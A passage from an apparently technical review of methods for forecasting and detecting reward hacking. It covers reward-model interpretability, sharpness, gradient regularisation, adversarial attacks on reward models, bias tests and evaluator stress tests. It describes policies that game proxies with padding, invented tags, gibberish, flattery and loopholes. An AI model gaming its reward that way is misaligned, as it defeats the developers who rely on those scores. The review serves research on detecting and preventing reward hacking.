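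The method also needs a policy already trained on the reward, so it can't be applied to the reward function alone. The search skips any action that this policy would take with a probability of 0.3% or less. This keeps the alternatives realistic, but the search could miss a loophole that the policy hasn't yet learned to exploit.

### Maps for text

The text equivalent of an occlusion map is made by removing words. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) replaces one token at a time with a blank padding token and records the change in the reward. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) hides tokens in different combinations and averages each token's effect, since a word's contribution can depend on the words around it. Thirty tokens have more than a billion such combinations, so the averages for long answers have to be estimated.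 Both papers use the results to spread a reward over the tokens of an answer, not to look for flaws in the reward function.

A blurred picture still looks like a picture, but a sentence with words missing may be unlike anything the reward model has seen, which would make its score an extrapolation. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, avoid this by having a language model rewrite answers into other well-formed answers. They make the preferred answer in a pair worse, or the other one better, in one of 15 ways, such as clarity or harmlessness, and check whether the preference flips. In an example about school exams, making the better answer vaguer lowered its score, but it still ranked first. Making it encourage cheating flipped the preference.

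These rewrites should stay close to the original. Text has no agreed measure of distance, so Jiang and colleagues report two: the number of word edits and the distance between numerical representations of meaning. The 15 attributes limit what the method can find, because somebody had to think of each one beforehand.

### Scoring every one-token answer

Text has an advantage over images because a language model's vocabulary is finite, so a computer can score every one-token answer to a prompt. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, using ten open reward models and the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Four of the models were built on Google's Gemma, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and six on Meta's Llama 3 family, which has about 128,000.

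The lists differed widely, even between two models from the same developer. The Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" highest and put "sonder", an obscure word coined in 2012, near the top. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest. The lowest-scoring words were slurs and words for violence in the Gemma-based model, and mostly fragments of computer code in the Llama-based model. Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, perhaps because they appear mostly in rejected answers in the training data.

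All ten score distributions were skewed to the right, with many low scores and a few high ones, which is a weaker property than having a heavy tail. Most models also gave higher scores to more common words, partly because positive words are common. After adjusting for sentiment, this effect remained clear in five of the ten models when the prompt said "greatest" and in only two when it said "best".

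Christian and colleagues compared the models with people using data from a website where volunteers choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. If there are no ties, the average correlations imply that two reward models order a random pair the same way about 78% of the time, and that a reward model agrees with the volunteers about 65% of the time. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and another ranked "Sports bra" first. Out of more than 7,000 items, the volunteers ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the models ranked it around 6,600th on average. The volunteers aren't a representative sample, so a model that differs from their ranking isn't always wrong.

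When two models disagree this much, at least one must be wrong, but it takes a person who knows what a sensible answer looks like to tell which. Also, many of the clearest flaws were scores that were too low. These can do harm by making a policy avoid certain words, but a policy hacks a reward by finding scores that are too high.

One-token answers are also a tiny fraction of all possible answers. With Gemma's vocabulary there are about 65 billion two-token answers and 17 quadrillion three-token ones. The highest one-token score from the smaller Gemma model was 4.6, but a search found a three-token answer, "LIFE" with a formatting mark and a full stop, that scored 9.4. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead that large means a 99% chance that the three-token answer is preferred. The complete list of one-token scores didn't show that punctuation and formatting could add so much.

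Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) extended the method to 54 prompts in a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, and traced some of the differences to the language models that the reward models were built on. Reward models built on Llama favoured words about achievement and those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, even when the preference data and training were identical.

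They also compared the language models directly, using the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities p and q that two models give a token. This ratio was often most extreme for junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by the average probability:

½(p + q)·(log q − log p)

A junk token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion has an unweighted score of 6.9, while a word that goes from 10% to 30% has a score of 1.1. After weighting, the word scores 0.22 and the junk token scores almost zero. A developer could filter a list of reward scores similarly, but would need the starting policy as well as the reward.

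### Looking inside a reward model

Newer tools show how a reward model arrives at a score. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model that computes its score from features designed to be readable, so a developer can trace a high score to particular features. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) provides software for existing reward models, which compute the score as a weighted sum of the network's final internal values. Each layer adds to those values, so the software can split the score exactly into contributions from each component and plot them.

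The contribution plots can mislead readers about what the score depends on. Nadaf took a preferred and a rejected answer, replaced one component's output on the preferred answer with its output on the rejected one, and measured the change in score. For one pair, a component in the last layer contributed the most to the score, 5.6 points, but replacing its output had almost no effect. Replacing the output of a component in the first layer changed the score by 30 points. Across three pairs per model, the average rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.26 in one reward model and −0.03 in another. This is very little data, but it gives no reason to trust the plots as a guide to causes.

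The software also includes a test that is closer to the aim of predicting reward hacking. It estimates which aspects of quality a set of evaluations fails to cover. Nadaf proposes deliberately leaving one aspect out of the evaluations, checking whether the software identifies it, and then training a policy to see whether that aspect gets worse. Nadaf has not yet run this experiment.

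## Measurements of sharpness

Interpreting a plot or a saliency map takes expertise. If policies usually hack a reward by climbing narrow peaks, a single number for sharpness, meaning how steep the reward is around a policy's current answers, might give a similar warning automatically. Two groups tested this in 2026, one on image generators and one on language models. Both found that sharpness and hacking tended to occur together, but they measured sharpness during training, when hacking might already have begun.

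### The worst small change to an image

An adversarial attack changes an image too little for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim treat reward hacking as a similar failure, in which an image generator raises its score through small changes that don't improve the picture. They measure the sharpness of a reward model r by how much score an image x loses under the worst small change, averaged over many images:

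S₁ = E[r(x) − min r(x + ε)], with the minimum over all changes ε such that ‖ε‖ < ρ

Here ‖ε‖ is the length of the change, treating an image as a long list of numbers. Finding the worst change exactly would take a search for every image, so Kim and Sim take one step of length ρ in the direction in which the score falls fastest:

S₁ ≈ E[r(x) − r(x − ρ·∇r(x)/‖∇r(x)‖)]

The length of the gradient ∇r(x) is the reward's slope in the steepest direction, so for small ρ the reward falls by about ρ times that length. If the length is 50 and ρ is 0.01, the image loses about 0.5 points. The approximation fails at the top of a peak, where the gradient is zero however narrow the peak is. Kim and Sim note that they could have taken several steps, but that a single step correlated best with how well the reward generalised. Choosing the measure by its correlation may inflate the correlations they report.

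They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, to score higher on HPSv2, a reward model that imitates people's preferences between images. Throughout training they tracked sharpness (S₁) and measured image quality with two other preference models, PickScore and ImageReward. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.802 with PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward.

PickScore and ImageReward are also proxies. Kim and Sim say that using them makes sense only if the models have different weaknesses, since exploiting a flaw that all three shared would look like an improvement. The correlations also compare stages of training, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate, so the number of training steps might have predicted the fall in quality just as well as sharpness did.

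Kim and Sim then trained generators on the flattened reward, which replaces an image's score with the lowest score among nearby images, and also on the lowest score under small changes to the generator's parameters. The second idea comes from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an existing technique for finding flat regions. The effect was largest with AlignProp, a training method that had shown signs of mild hacking.

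| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | HPSv2.1 (training reward) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with flattening | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |

Ordinary AlignProp raised the training reward and lowered PickScore, while flattening raised all three scores. Flattening raised the training reward by 7 points more than ordinary training did, and it also raised that reward with the other three training methods that Kim and Sim tried. If ordinary training had been gaining reward from narrow peaks, avoiding those peaks should have lowered the training reward somewhat, so some of the benefit probably came from more effective training in general. Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare images, but say that this study was too small for firm conclusions.

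Sharpness may matter more for these generators than for language models. All four training methods compute how the score would change with each pixel and use this to update the generator, so a steep but meaningless direction in the reward directly affects the update. Language-model training normally uses only the score.

### From flat parameters to an accurate proxy

Ackermann and colleagues argue that a language model policy on a flat part of its return surface should write answers that the proxy scores more accurately. Their argument starts from the gradient norm, the length of the gradient of the return with respect to the policy's parameters φ. Research on supervised learning has found that penalising the gradient norm steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the parameters have little effect on the loss.

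To relate parameters to answers, they treat each answer as a point in space and assume that the policy draws it from a normal distribution around some mean (a Gaussian policy). A small change in the parameters shifts the mean, and the answers shift with it. Where the return surface is flat, this shift lowers the reward only a little, so the proxy can't be very steep around the mean.

They call two answers a sharp pair, in effect, if they are within a distance δ of each other and their proxy scores differ by more than K. Suppose that moving the mean by up to D costs at most L̂ in return, and that the slope of the proxy changes by at most λ per unit of distance. The slope at the mean is then at most

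G = L̂/D + λD/2 + λ·E‖Z‖

where Z is the random difference between an answer and the mean. A sharp pair needs a slope above K/δ somewhere, and the slope can't reach that value within a distance r = (K/δ − G)/λ of the mean. At least one answer in the pair must lie further out, so

P(sharp pair) ≤ 2·P(‖Z‖ > r)

For example, suppose answers are points on a line, the policy has a standard deviation of 0.5, λ = 1 and K/δ = 2.5. If moving the mean by up to 0.5 causes a loss of at most 0.1, then at most 0.2% of pairs can be sharp, and this limit rises to 7% if the loss can reach 0.4.

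The last part of the argument connects sharp pairs to errors. Ackermann and colleagues assume that the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, so the true scores of two answers within δ of each other differ by at most Lδ. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the proxy gives one answer in a sharp pair a probability of more than σ(K) of being preferred, while its true probability is at most σ(Lδ). A standard inequality turns this gap in probability into a gap in loss:

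excess loss ≥ 2·(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))²·P(sharp pair), provided K > Lδ

The excess loss is how much worse the proxy is than the true reward at predicting preferences between the policy's answers. With K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and a 0.1 probability of a sharp pair, it is at least 2 × (0.881 − 0.622)² × 0.1, or about 0.013. This bound is small compared with 0.693, the loss of a reward model that gives every answer the same score. Even if K were infinite and the true scores were equal, the bound would be only 0.05.

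The inequality implies that a proxy with sharp pairs makes errors, but not that a proxy without them is accurate. For example, a reward model that gave an extra point to every answer in a broad, worthless category might have no sharp pairs.

### Assumptions that text may not meet

Text is discrete, and a language model isn't a Gaussian policy. The distance between two text answers also has no obvious definition. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring it by comparing a model's internal representations, so that texts with similar meanings would be close together.

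Even with such a distance, the true reward may not be smooth. Two solutions to a mathematics problem can have nearly the same meaning, except that one has a wrong sign and the wrong final answer. If their true scores differ by 5 points, Lδ must be at least 5, and the bound applies only to pairs that the proxy separates by more than 5 points. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the true reward in reasoning tasks arguably breaks the smoothness assumption.

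The limit on sharp pairs requires the proxy to be smooth as well, since λ limits how quickly its slope can change. The theory therefore doesn't cover a judge that gives whole-number scores, because those scores jump from one value to the next, even though such jumps seem to be the kind of cliff the theory is about. The argument gives a reason to expect flatness and accuracy to be connected in language models, but the evidence has to come from experiments.

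### Resetting the reference policy

Ackermann and colleagues first tested the connection on summaries of Reddit posts. They used a reward model with 8 billion parameters in place of the true reward, and trained a smaller proxy on its labels for pairs of summaries. While training a 1-billion-parameter policy against the proxy, they recorded the policy's gradient norm, its sharpness, and the proxy's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's current summaries. They estimated sharpness by changing the policy's parameters in 32 random ways and taking the largest fall in return.

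They trained this policy with reference resets, an existing technique in which the current policy periodically becomes the new reference for the KL penalty. After each reset the gradient norm spiked and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm, the sharpness and the proxy's loss fell together.

This pattern recurred after several resets, so it is less likely than the image result to reflect one slow drift. But all three quantities might fall because training was stabilizing. The sharpness estimate is also crude, because 32 random directions in a space of a billion parameters will rarely lie close to a steep one.

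Resets usually improved the final policies too. With resets, the 1-billion-parameter policy's summaries beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, as measured by the stand-in for the true reward, compared with 62.2% under an ordinary KL penalty. Resets helped two of the three other models and made almost no difference to the third, which was already winning 82.5% of the time.

A simple calculation shows why this is interesting. If each period of training reached its optimum, the policy after k periods would be

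πₖ(a) ∝ π₀(a)·exp(k·R(a)/β)

This is also the best policy for a single period with the penalty coefficient β divided by k. Five periods with β at 0.3 should therefore produce the same policy as one period with β at 0.06. In the experiment, the two approaches reached a similar proxy reward after 1,200 steps, but the true reward was much higher with resets. Both approaches used the same proxy and starting policy, so no analysis of only the proxy and starting policy could have predicted the difference.

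Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to resets, which they say lead the policy to flatter regions during training. They also suggest an explanation that doesn't depend on flatness, which is that each new reference keeps the policy near the good region it has just reached.

### Penalising the gradient

Gradient regularisation tests the idea more directly by maximising

J(φ) − γ‖∇J(φ)‖²

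where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The training program computes the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny distance along it, and computes the gradient again using the same answers. The difference between the two gradients indicates which way the surface becomes less steep. This is cheap compared with writing the answers. In one of their experiments, generating answers took 7.4 seconds per step, and the regularised update took 0.15 seconds instead of 0.06.

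In the summarisation task, a stronger regularisation penalty led to a lower Bradley-Terry loss. With a strong enough penalty, the loss fell below its starting value, so the proxy predicted preferences better between the trained policy's summaries than between the starting policy's. This is better evidence than a correlation alone, because Ackermann and colleagues set the strength of the penalty themselves.

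On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge received the problem, the correct answer and the policy's solution, and rated the solution's correctness from 1 to 5. One policy trained without regularisation learned to get higher scores by adding unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early and then declined, and the gradient norm increased as the hacking began.

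The table gives the test accuracy of a larger, 1.5-billion-parameter policy after training with either this judge or a rule that checks the final answer. Both rewards also included points for formatting.

| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter policy | LLM judge | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 67.8% | 75.7% |

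Gradient regularisation also improved results by about 3 points with the rule, which is much harder to exploit, so it seems to improve training in other ways too. That can't explain the collapse to 1.9% without gradient regularisation, but it might account for part of the method's 12-point lead over the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues didn't tune the strength of either penalty for the mathematics experiments. The results for the larger policy come from single runs, but the ranking was the same for a 0.5-billion-parameter policy that they trained three times, with average accuracies of 20.7%, 24.2% and 41.0%.

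### Delaying a hack without preventing it

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable independent test. Deng, Huang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with a deliberate loophole in the prompts, then measured the true reward on problems without the loophole. After one pass through the training problems, the true reward was 0.19 with ordinary training, 0.39 with gradient regularisation and 0.44 with SAM. After two passes, it was zero for all three. At the strength they used, the penalty only delayed the collapse, though a stronger penalty might have delayed it for longer.

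A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a policy gives either ordinary answers or answers that exploit a loophole. The two kinds are within δ of each other, and the proxy scores the loophole answers just over 2 points higher. The policy has one parameter, the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that it uses the loophole. The gradient of its return is then about 2p(1 − p), which is also the probability that two of its answers form a sharp pair. With Lδ at 0.5 as before, the bound gives the least possible excess loss.

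| Probability of the loophole | Gradient, and probability of a sharp pair | Minimum excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.000002 | 0.0000003 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.067 |
| 99% | 0.02 | 0.003 |

The gradient is tiny before the policy finds the loophole, largest when half its answers use it, and tiny again when nearly all of them do. A penalty on the gradient therefore slows the rise in p, the share of answers that use the loophole, until p reaches one half, and then speeds it up. In this example, the penalty stops the rise if γ is above about 2.6. With a weaker penalty, the policy ends up using the loophole every time. By then its return surface is flat and it writes almost no sharp pairs.

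The gradient norm can therefore mislead a developer. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, reports that policies trained without a KL penalty had consistently smaller gradient norms and higher training rewards than policies trained with one, but did substantially worse in the final evaluation. It suggests that the policies without the penalty had quickly collapsed into a narrow range of high-scoring behaviour, which left little for further updates to change. A small gradient can also mean that the reward, correct or not, barely distinguishes between the policy's answers.

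Deng, Huang and colleagues propose watching the direction of parameter changes instead of steepness. They compared the main direction of change at steps 20 and 80 of training. The two directions had an average similarity of around 0.8 (1 means identical) in a run without hacking and about 0.2 lower in a run with hacking. But ordinary training had nearly reached its maximum proxy reward within about 50 steps, so the comparison spans the period when hacking took over and can't have predicted it.

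They also restricted updates to directions learned from a short period of training on examples without the loophole. This kept the true reward above 0.5 after two passes, but the method requires those examples, which contain information about the true goal that neither the reward's shape nor the gradient provides.

### Peaks that are wide and wrong

Ackermann and colleagues warn that gradient regularisation could itself cause reward hacking if a proxy has flat but incorrect maxima. They did not see this in their experiments and knew of no proxy with such maxima.

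*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) reports what may be a false peak in a reward function. The paper studies process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Adding 100 specially chosen tokens to flawed solutions raised one model's average score from 0.24 to 0.95. High scores survived small changes to these tokens, and the volume under the reward surface around them was 2.2 times as large as around random tokens, so the false peak was fairly wide.

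This measure mixes height with width, because a tall narrow peak can enclose as much volume as a low broad one. The comparison with random tokens also doesn't show whether the false peak was wider than the peaks around correct solutions, which a developer would need to know to tell them apart.

A much smaller experiment separates broad flaws from isolated ones more cleanly. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny language model on 64 multiplication problems. The checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer for each problem, so the number of errors stayed fixed while they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. The flaw is an isolated peak among the problems if the checker accepts a given wrong answer for only one of them, and a plateau if it accepts that answer for all 64.

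Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. Training reduced this to 2.5% when each wrong answer worked on only one problem. When the same wrong answer worked on every problem, the average was 16%, but this depended heavily on one of ten runs. At three times the learning rate, though, the share of wrong answers on the plateau rose in every run, by an average of 60 percentage points.

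Training tends to remove an isolated flaw and can reinforce a broad one because all the problems share the model's parameters. Rejecting a wrong answer on one problem makes the model less likely to give it on the others. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems sharing the wrong answer no longer mattered.

Smoothness here refers to similarity across problems, whereas Ackermann and colleagues consider different answers to the same problem. Still, a developer who looked only for isolated peaks would have fixed the less dangerous flaws. Li and colleagues found that two repairs to the checker could remove the same number of errors but lead to true accuracies up to 38 points apart. They recommend first removing the errors that the model already makes on many problems.

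### Sharpness before training

A developer could calculate most of these indicators before training, using images or answers from the starting policy. One newer indicator also avoids having to choose a distance between texts. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider small changes to the reward model instead of to the answer. For a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of internal values h, Ono and colleagues calculate how far the weights would have to move before training switched from reinforcing an answer to suppressing it, or the reverse:

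Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

Here A is the answer's score minus the average for its group, and h̄ is the group's average internal values. Suppose two answers both score 0.5 above average, but the internal values of the first are 2 units from the group's average and those of the second are 10 units away. Then Δ is 0.25 for the first and 0.05 for the second. The second answer's good score comes from unusual features, and a slightly different reward model might have scored it below average.

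Ono and colleagues reduce the influence of answers with a small Δ during training. In most of their experiments, this led to a higher win rate than the alternatives, which included ensembles of reward models. They recalculate Δ for each new batch of the policy's answers, so they also measure it during training.

No published study appears to have measured sharpness before training and then checked whether it predicted which runs would hack. *SimHack*, by Deng and colleagues, uses the training recipe and the starting policy's behaviour, not sharpness, to forecast when hacking will begin. Kim and Sim compared one reward with a flattened version of itself, and Ackermann and colleagues compared ways of training on the same reward. Neither result establishes that sharper rewards are generally easier to hack.

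For a direct test, researchers could take several reward models of similar accuracy, put their scores on a common scale, and measure how sharp each one is around the same starting policy's answers. They would then train a policy on each reward with the same recipe and see whether the sharper rewards are hacked earlier or more often. This test could still miss loopholes that the starting policy rarely uses, so researchers would need to search for those deliberately.

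## Searching learned rewards for bad answers that score well

A starting policy may almost never write the answers that exploit a loophole, so sampling from it can easily miss them. A developer can search for them instead. The targets are high points of the reward landscape that some reference rejects. In the simplest version, an attack on a proxy reward R succeeds if it finds two answers a and b to the same prompt such that

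R(a) > R(b) but R*(a) < R*(b)

where R* is a reference that stands in for the true reward. The reference may be a person, a stronger judge, a second reward model or a known correct answer. The search can't do without one, because an excellent answer is a high point too. This makes it more than reward-only analysis, but it doesn't require the policy or the training recipe, so most versions can run before policy training begins.

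### Training an attacker

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) introduce Adv-RM, a method that trains a language model to write the bad answers. This attacker is itself a policy, and its reward compares two reward models whose scores are on a common scale:

attacker's reward = R₁(answer) − λ·R₂(answer)

Here R₁ is the target, R₂ is another reward model, and λ is around 10. The formula applies only if the target scores the answer above its average score for ordinary answers to that prompt. Otherwise the attacker receives a much lower reward.

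Suppose λ is 10 and scores are in standard deviations from the average. An answer that scores 4 on the target and 1 on the other model gives the attacker a reward of −6, while an answer that scores 1 and −3 gives it 31. The attacker therefore learns to write answers that score slightly above average on the target and far below average on the other model. When Bukharin and colleagues gave the two models equal weight, the success rate fell from 93% to 16% in a test where a larger reward model served as the reference. With equal weights, the attacker can get a high reward for answers that both models score highly, if the target's score is much higher.

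They then attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of a public benchmark, and asked people and two language models whether the attacker's answers were worse than ordinary ones.

| Target | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 | Success, Llama 405B | Overrated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | Repeat the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | Contain nonsense in the middle of a long text |
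| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | Lack punctuation |

The paper's summary gives success rates of over 80%, which is slightly too high for the largest model. The choice of reference makes a bigger difference. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the success rate was 83% with people as the reference and 24% with Llama 405B. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may also fool language-model judges.

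Each target had its own weakness, and attacks on one Nemotron model didn't work on the other. Like an ensemble, the method misses errors that both reward models share.

To test whether the attacks could improve a reward model, they trained new 8-billion-parameter reward models with about 1,000 extra preference pairs, in which an ordinary answer beat an adversarial one. After two rounds of attack and retraining, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the repaired reward models kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on ordinary reward models. Their best quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that hacking started later. Adding many more adversarial pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar.

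The whole procedure took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Training one attacker takes about as much compute as training one policy, so this kind of forecast takes no less compute than training a policy and watching what happens. Its added benefit is a set of bad answers that can go straight into the reward model's training data.

The attacks also help explain why penalising disagreement between reward models has had mixed results. Disagreement had almost no correlation with quality among the starting policy's answers (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 among the attacker's. It is therefore a useful warning when it is extreme, but mostly noise for ordinary answers.

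### High scores for meaningless text

Adv-RM's attacker writes more or less readable answers. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) dropped that restriction and used only the target's scores to train attackers to find meaningless text. They didn't need a second reward model, because anyone can see that the text is gibberish.

One target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. It gave reference answers written by GPT-5 an average score of 17.5. Two versions of the attack produced gibberish with average scores of 33.6 and 43.8, and all 800 responses from the second version outscored the reference answer to the same prompt. Across both versions and both targets, 93% to 100% of responses beat the reference.

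The peaks are rare, and it took an optimised search to find them. Random tokens averaged −3.4 on the first target and none outscored a reference answer, so these reward models don't simply overrate anything unfamiliar. At least some of the peaks are also steep. When Zhang and colleagues cut one attack's responses from 2,048 tokens to 1,792, the average score fell from above 30 to about 7. A plot of the scores of shorter versions would not have revealed the peak.

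### Searching near ordinary answers

A policy is more likely to find flaws close to the text it already writes. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) searches for such flaws by letting the reward model steer a language model as it writes. At each step, the language model proposes its most likely next tokens, and the method picks one by how it changes the score. If the language model normally writes good answers, the method favours tokens that lower the score, which produces good answers that the reward model underrates. To find overrated bad answers, the method starts from a model trained on reversed preferences and favours tokens that raise the score.

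The method was clearly better than random changes or prompted rewrites at finding good answers with low scores. It was only about as good as those methods at finding bad answers with high scores, which matter most for reward hacking. Pathmanathan and Huang then retrained reward models with about 10% more data, made from the failures the method found. On average, the new models were more robust to padding, repetition and misspellings, but their accuracy on unaltered answers fell by 0.6 points on one dataset and 1.7 on the other. The method doesn't explain why the failures happen, and Pathmanathan and Huang say that generating every possible failure may be infeasible.

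### Testing for particular biases

If a developer already suspects a bias, a controlled comparison is simpler than a search. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers, changing one feature of an answer at a time.

A test for length bias paired an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem with either a short or a long correct solution. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution equally often in both cases. The oldest of the five models tested preferred it more often when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove this bias, had the opposite one and sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

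Expressing doubt lowered scores too. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers reduced the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. All five models gave higher scores to wrong answers stated plainly than to the same answers with a hedge. When the prompt included a user's wrong suggestion, the models scored that suggestion highest in 24% to 63% of cases, on questions they otherwise got right.

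Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases by finding the direction in a reward model's internal values that separates, say, long answers from short ones, and removing it. This worked for length and hedging, and less consistently for a preference for answers in certain positions. It didn't work for agreement with the user, because removing that direction also made the reward models less likely to favor answers that agreed with users who were right. Fein and colleagues did not examine whether policies learn these biases during training.

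Such tests only find biases that somebody has thought of. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to compare two answers and describe what made a reward model score one above the other. They check each description by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. Both checks succeeded for 38% to 48% of the descriptions, depending on the models involved, compared with 35% to 38% for descriptions by GPT-4o.

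From 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model, He and colleagues identified six suspicious preferences. These included padding, repeating the user's details, a more formal style ("You may anticipate" instead of "You can expect"), decisive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty. A test for overconfidence alone could easily miss the last of these, because it looks like good calibration.

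They then retrained three reward models on examples in which a worse answer had one of these features. Their scores on a benchmark of reward-hacking examples rose by 7.6, 8.5 and 1.0 points. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised the scores by 4.6, 6.0 and 0.6 points, so knowing the biases accounted for less than half of each gain. The experiment included no policy training.

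Reward models that score each step of a solution can have flaws that follow from how they combine the scores. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, consider the case where the overall score is the average over steps. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r, adding m steps with an average score of r′ changes the overall score by

(m / (k + m))·(r′ − r)

For example, if a solution's five steps average 0.6, adding five harmless restatements that average 0.9 raises the overall score to 0.75. Padding raises the score whenever the restatements score above the solution's average, and a developer can learn this from the formula and a few test scores.

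Across five such reward models and 4,687 solutions, the worst weakness differed from model to model. Padding raised the score by more than 10% in 48% of cases for one model, and reordering steps did so in 33% of cases for another. The model most vulnerable to padding was also the one whose scores on ordinary solutions correlated best with correctness, so accuracy on those solutions did not indicate robustness. Shihab and colleagues deliberately kept these attacks simple and expect that adaptive ones could find more weaknesses.

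### A stress test during training

All of these methods work on a finished reward model, so a developer can apply them before training a policy. The evaluator stress test, which Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) describe in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, instead examines a policy's answers at successive checkpoints during training. It makes five versions of each answer with a different format, such as bullet points instead of paragraphs, and five with altered content but the same format. It then calculates

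G = Δ_format / (Δ_format + Δ_content)

where each Δ is the average amount by which the judge's score falls. (The paper adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) If G is above a threshold τ, here 0.6, the score depends mostly on format and the test flags the answer.

The paper includes a theorem meant to guarantee that flagged answers are overrated. If J is the judge's score and H is the score that people would give, it states that G > τ implies

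E[J − H] ≥ (τ / (1 − τ))·Δ_content − δ − β·M

Here δ limits how much reformatting can change human preferences, β is the error rate of the check on the rewrites, and M is the largest change in the judge's score.

The printed proof omits the judge's error on the reformatted answer. Suppose people would give an answer 0.8 in either format, while the judge gives it 0.8 as written and 0.5 after reformatting. If changing the content lowers the judge's score by 0.1, G is 0.75. With perfect rewrites, the theorem would then imply that the judge overrates the original by at least 0.15, but the judge's score of 0.8 for the original is correct. The theorem therefore also requires that the judge doesn't underrate the reformatted version.

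Even with that condition, the bound guarantees nothing when its right-hand side is negative, as in the paper's example of a hacked answer, where Δ_format is 0.31 and Δ_content is −0.12.

The experimental results don't depend on the theorem. Akter and colleagues trained language models on four tasks and combined the stress test with two other detectors, one of which tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings. With GPT-4 as the judge, 74% of the combined system's alarms were correct, and it detected 79% of the cases people had labelled as hacking. In runs with ten checkpoints, it raised the alarm a median of three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality.

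This lead can't be attributed to the stress test alone. The correlation tracker, which needs human ratings, raised the alarm at checkpoints 3 and 4 in the two runs the paper describes in detail. Those alarms are hard to reconcile with the stated protocol, which reserves the first five checkpoints for calibration and allows no alarms during them. On its own, the stress test caught 76% of hacks that relied on format but only 12% to 18% of other hacks, such as invented citations, confident falsehoods and flattery.

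Akter and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that is closer to predicting hacking from the reward itself. Across 600 runs in five artificial environments, they varied how closely the reward matched the true goal, how often it gave feedback, and how complex it was. A close match lowered the rate of hacking by 31% and frequent feedback lowered it by 19%, while complexity raised it by 9%. A developer could assess feedback frequency and complexity without knowing the true goal, but not how closely the reward matches it, which was the strongest predictor. They designed the environments to exaggerate the contrasts, and expect smaller effects in practice.

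### Removing one bias can strengthen another

The newer reward models that penalise long answers suggest that fixing one flaw can create another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Bias Substitution* by training a 3-billion-parameter policy with a length penalty. The strongest penalty subtracted 8 points per 100 tokens, so omitting a ten-token hedge raised the score by 0.8 points.

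The penalty shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Training without the penalty left both confidence and open-ended accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes. Some of the lost accuracy may come from having less room to work out an answer rather than from overconfidence.

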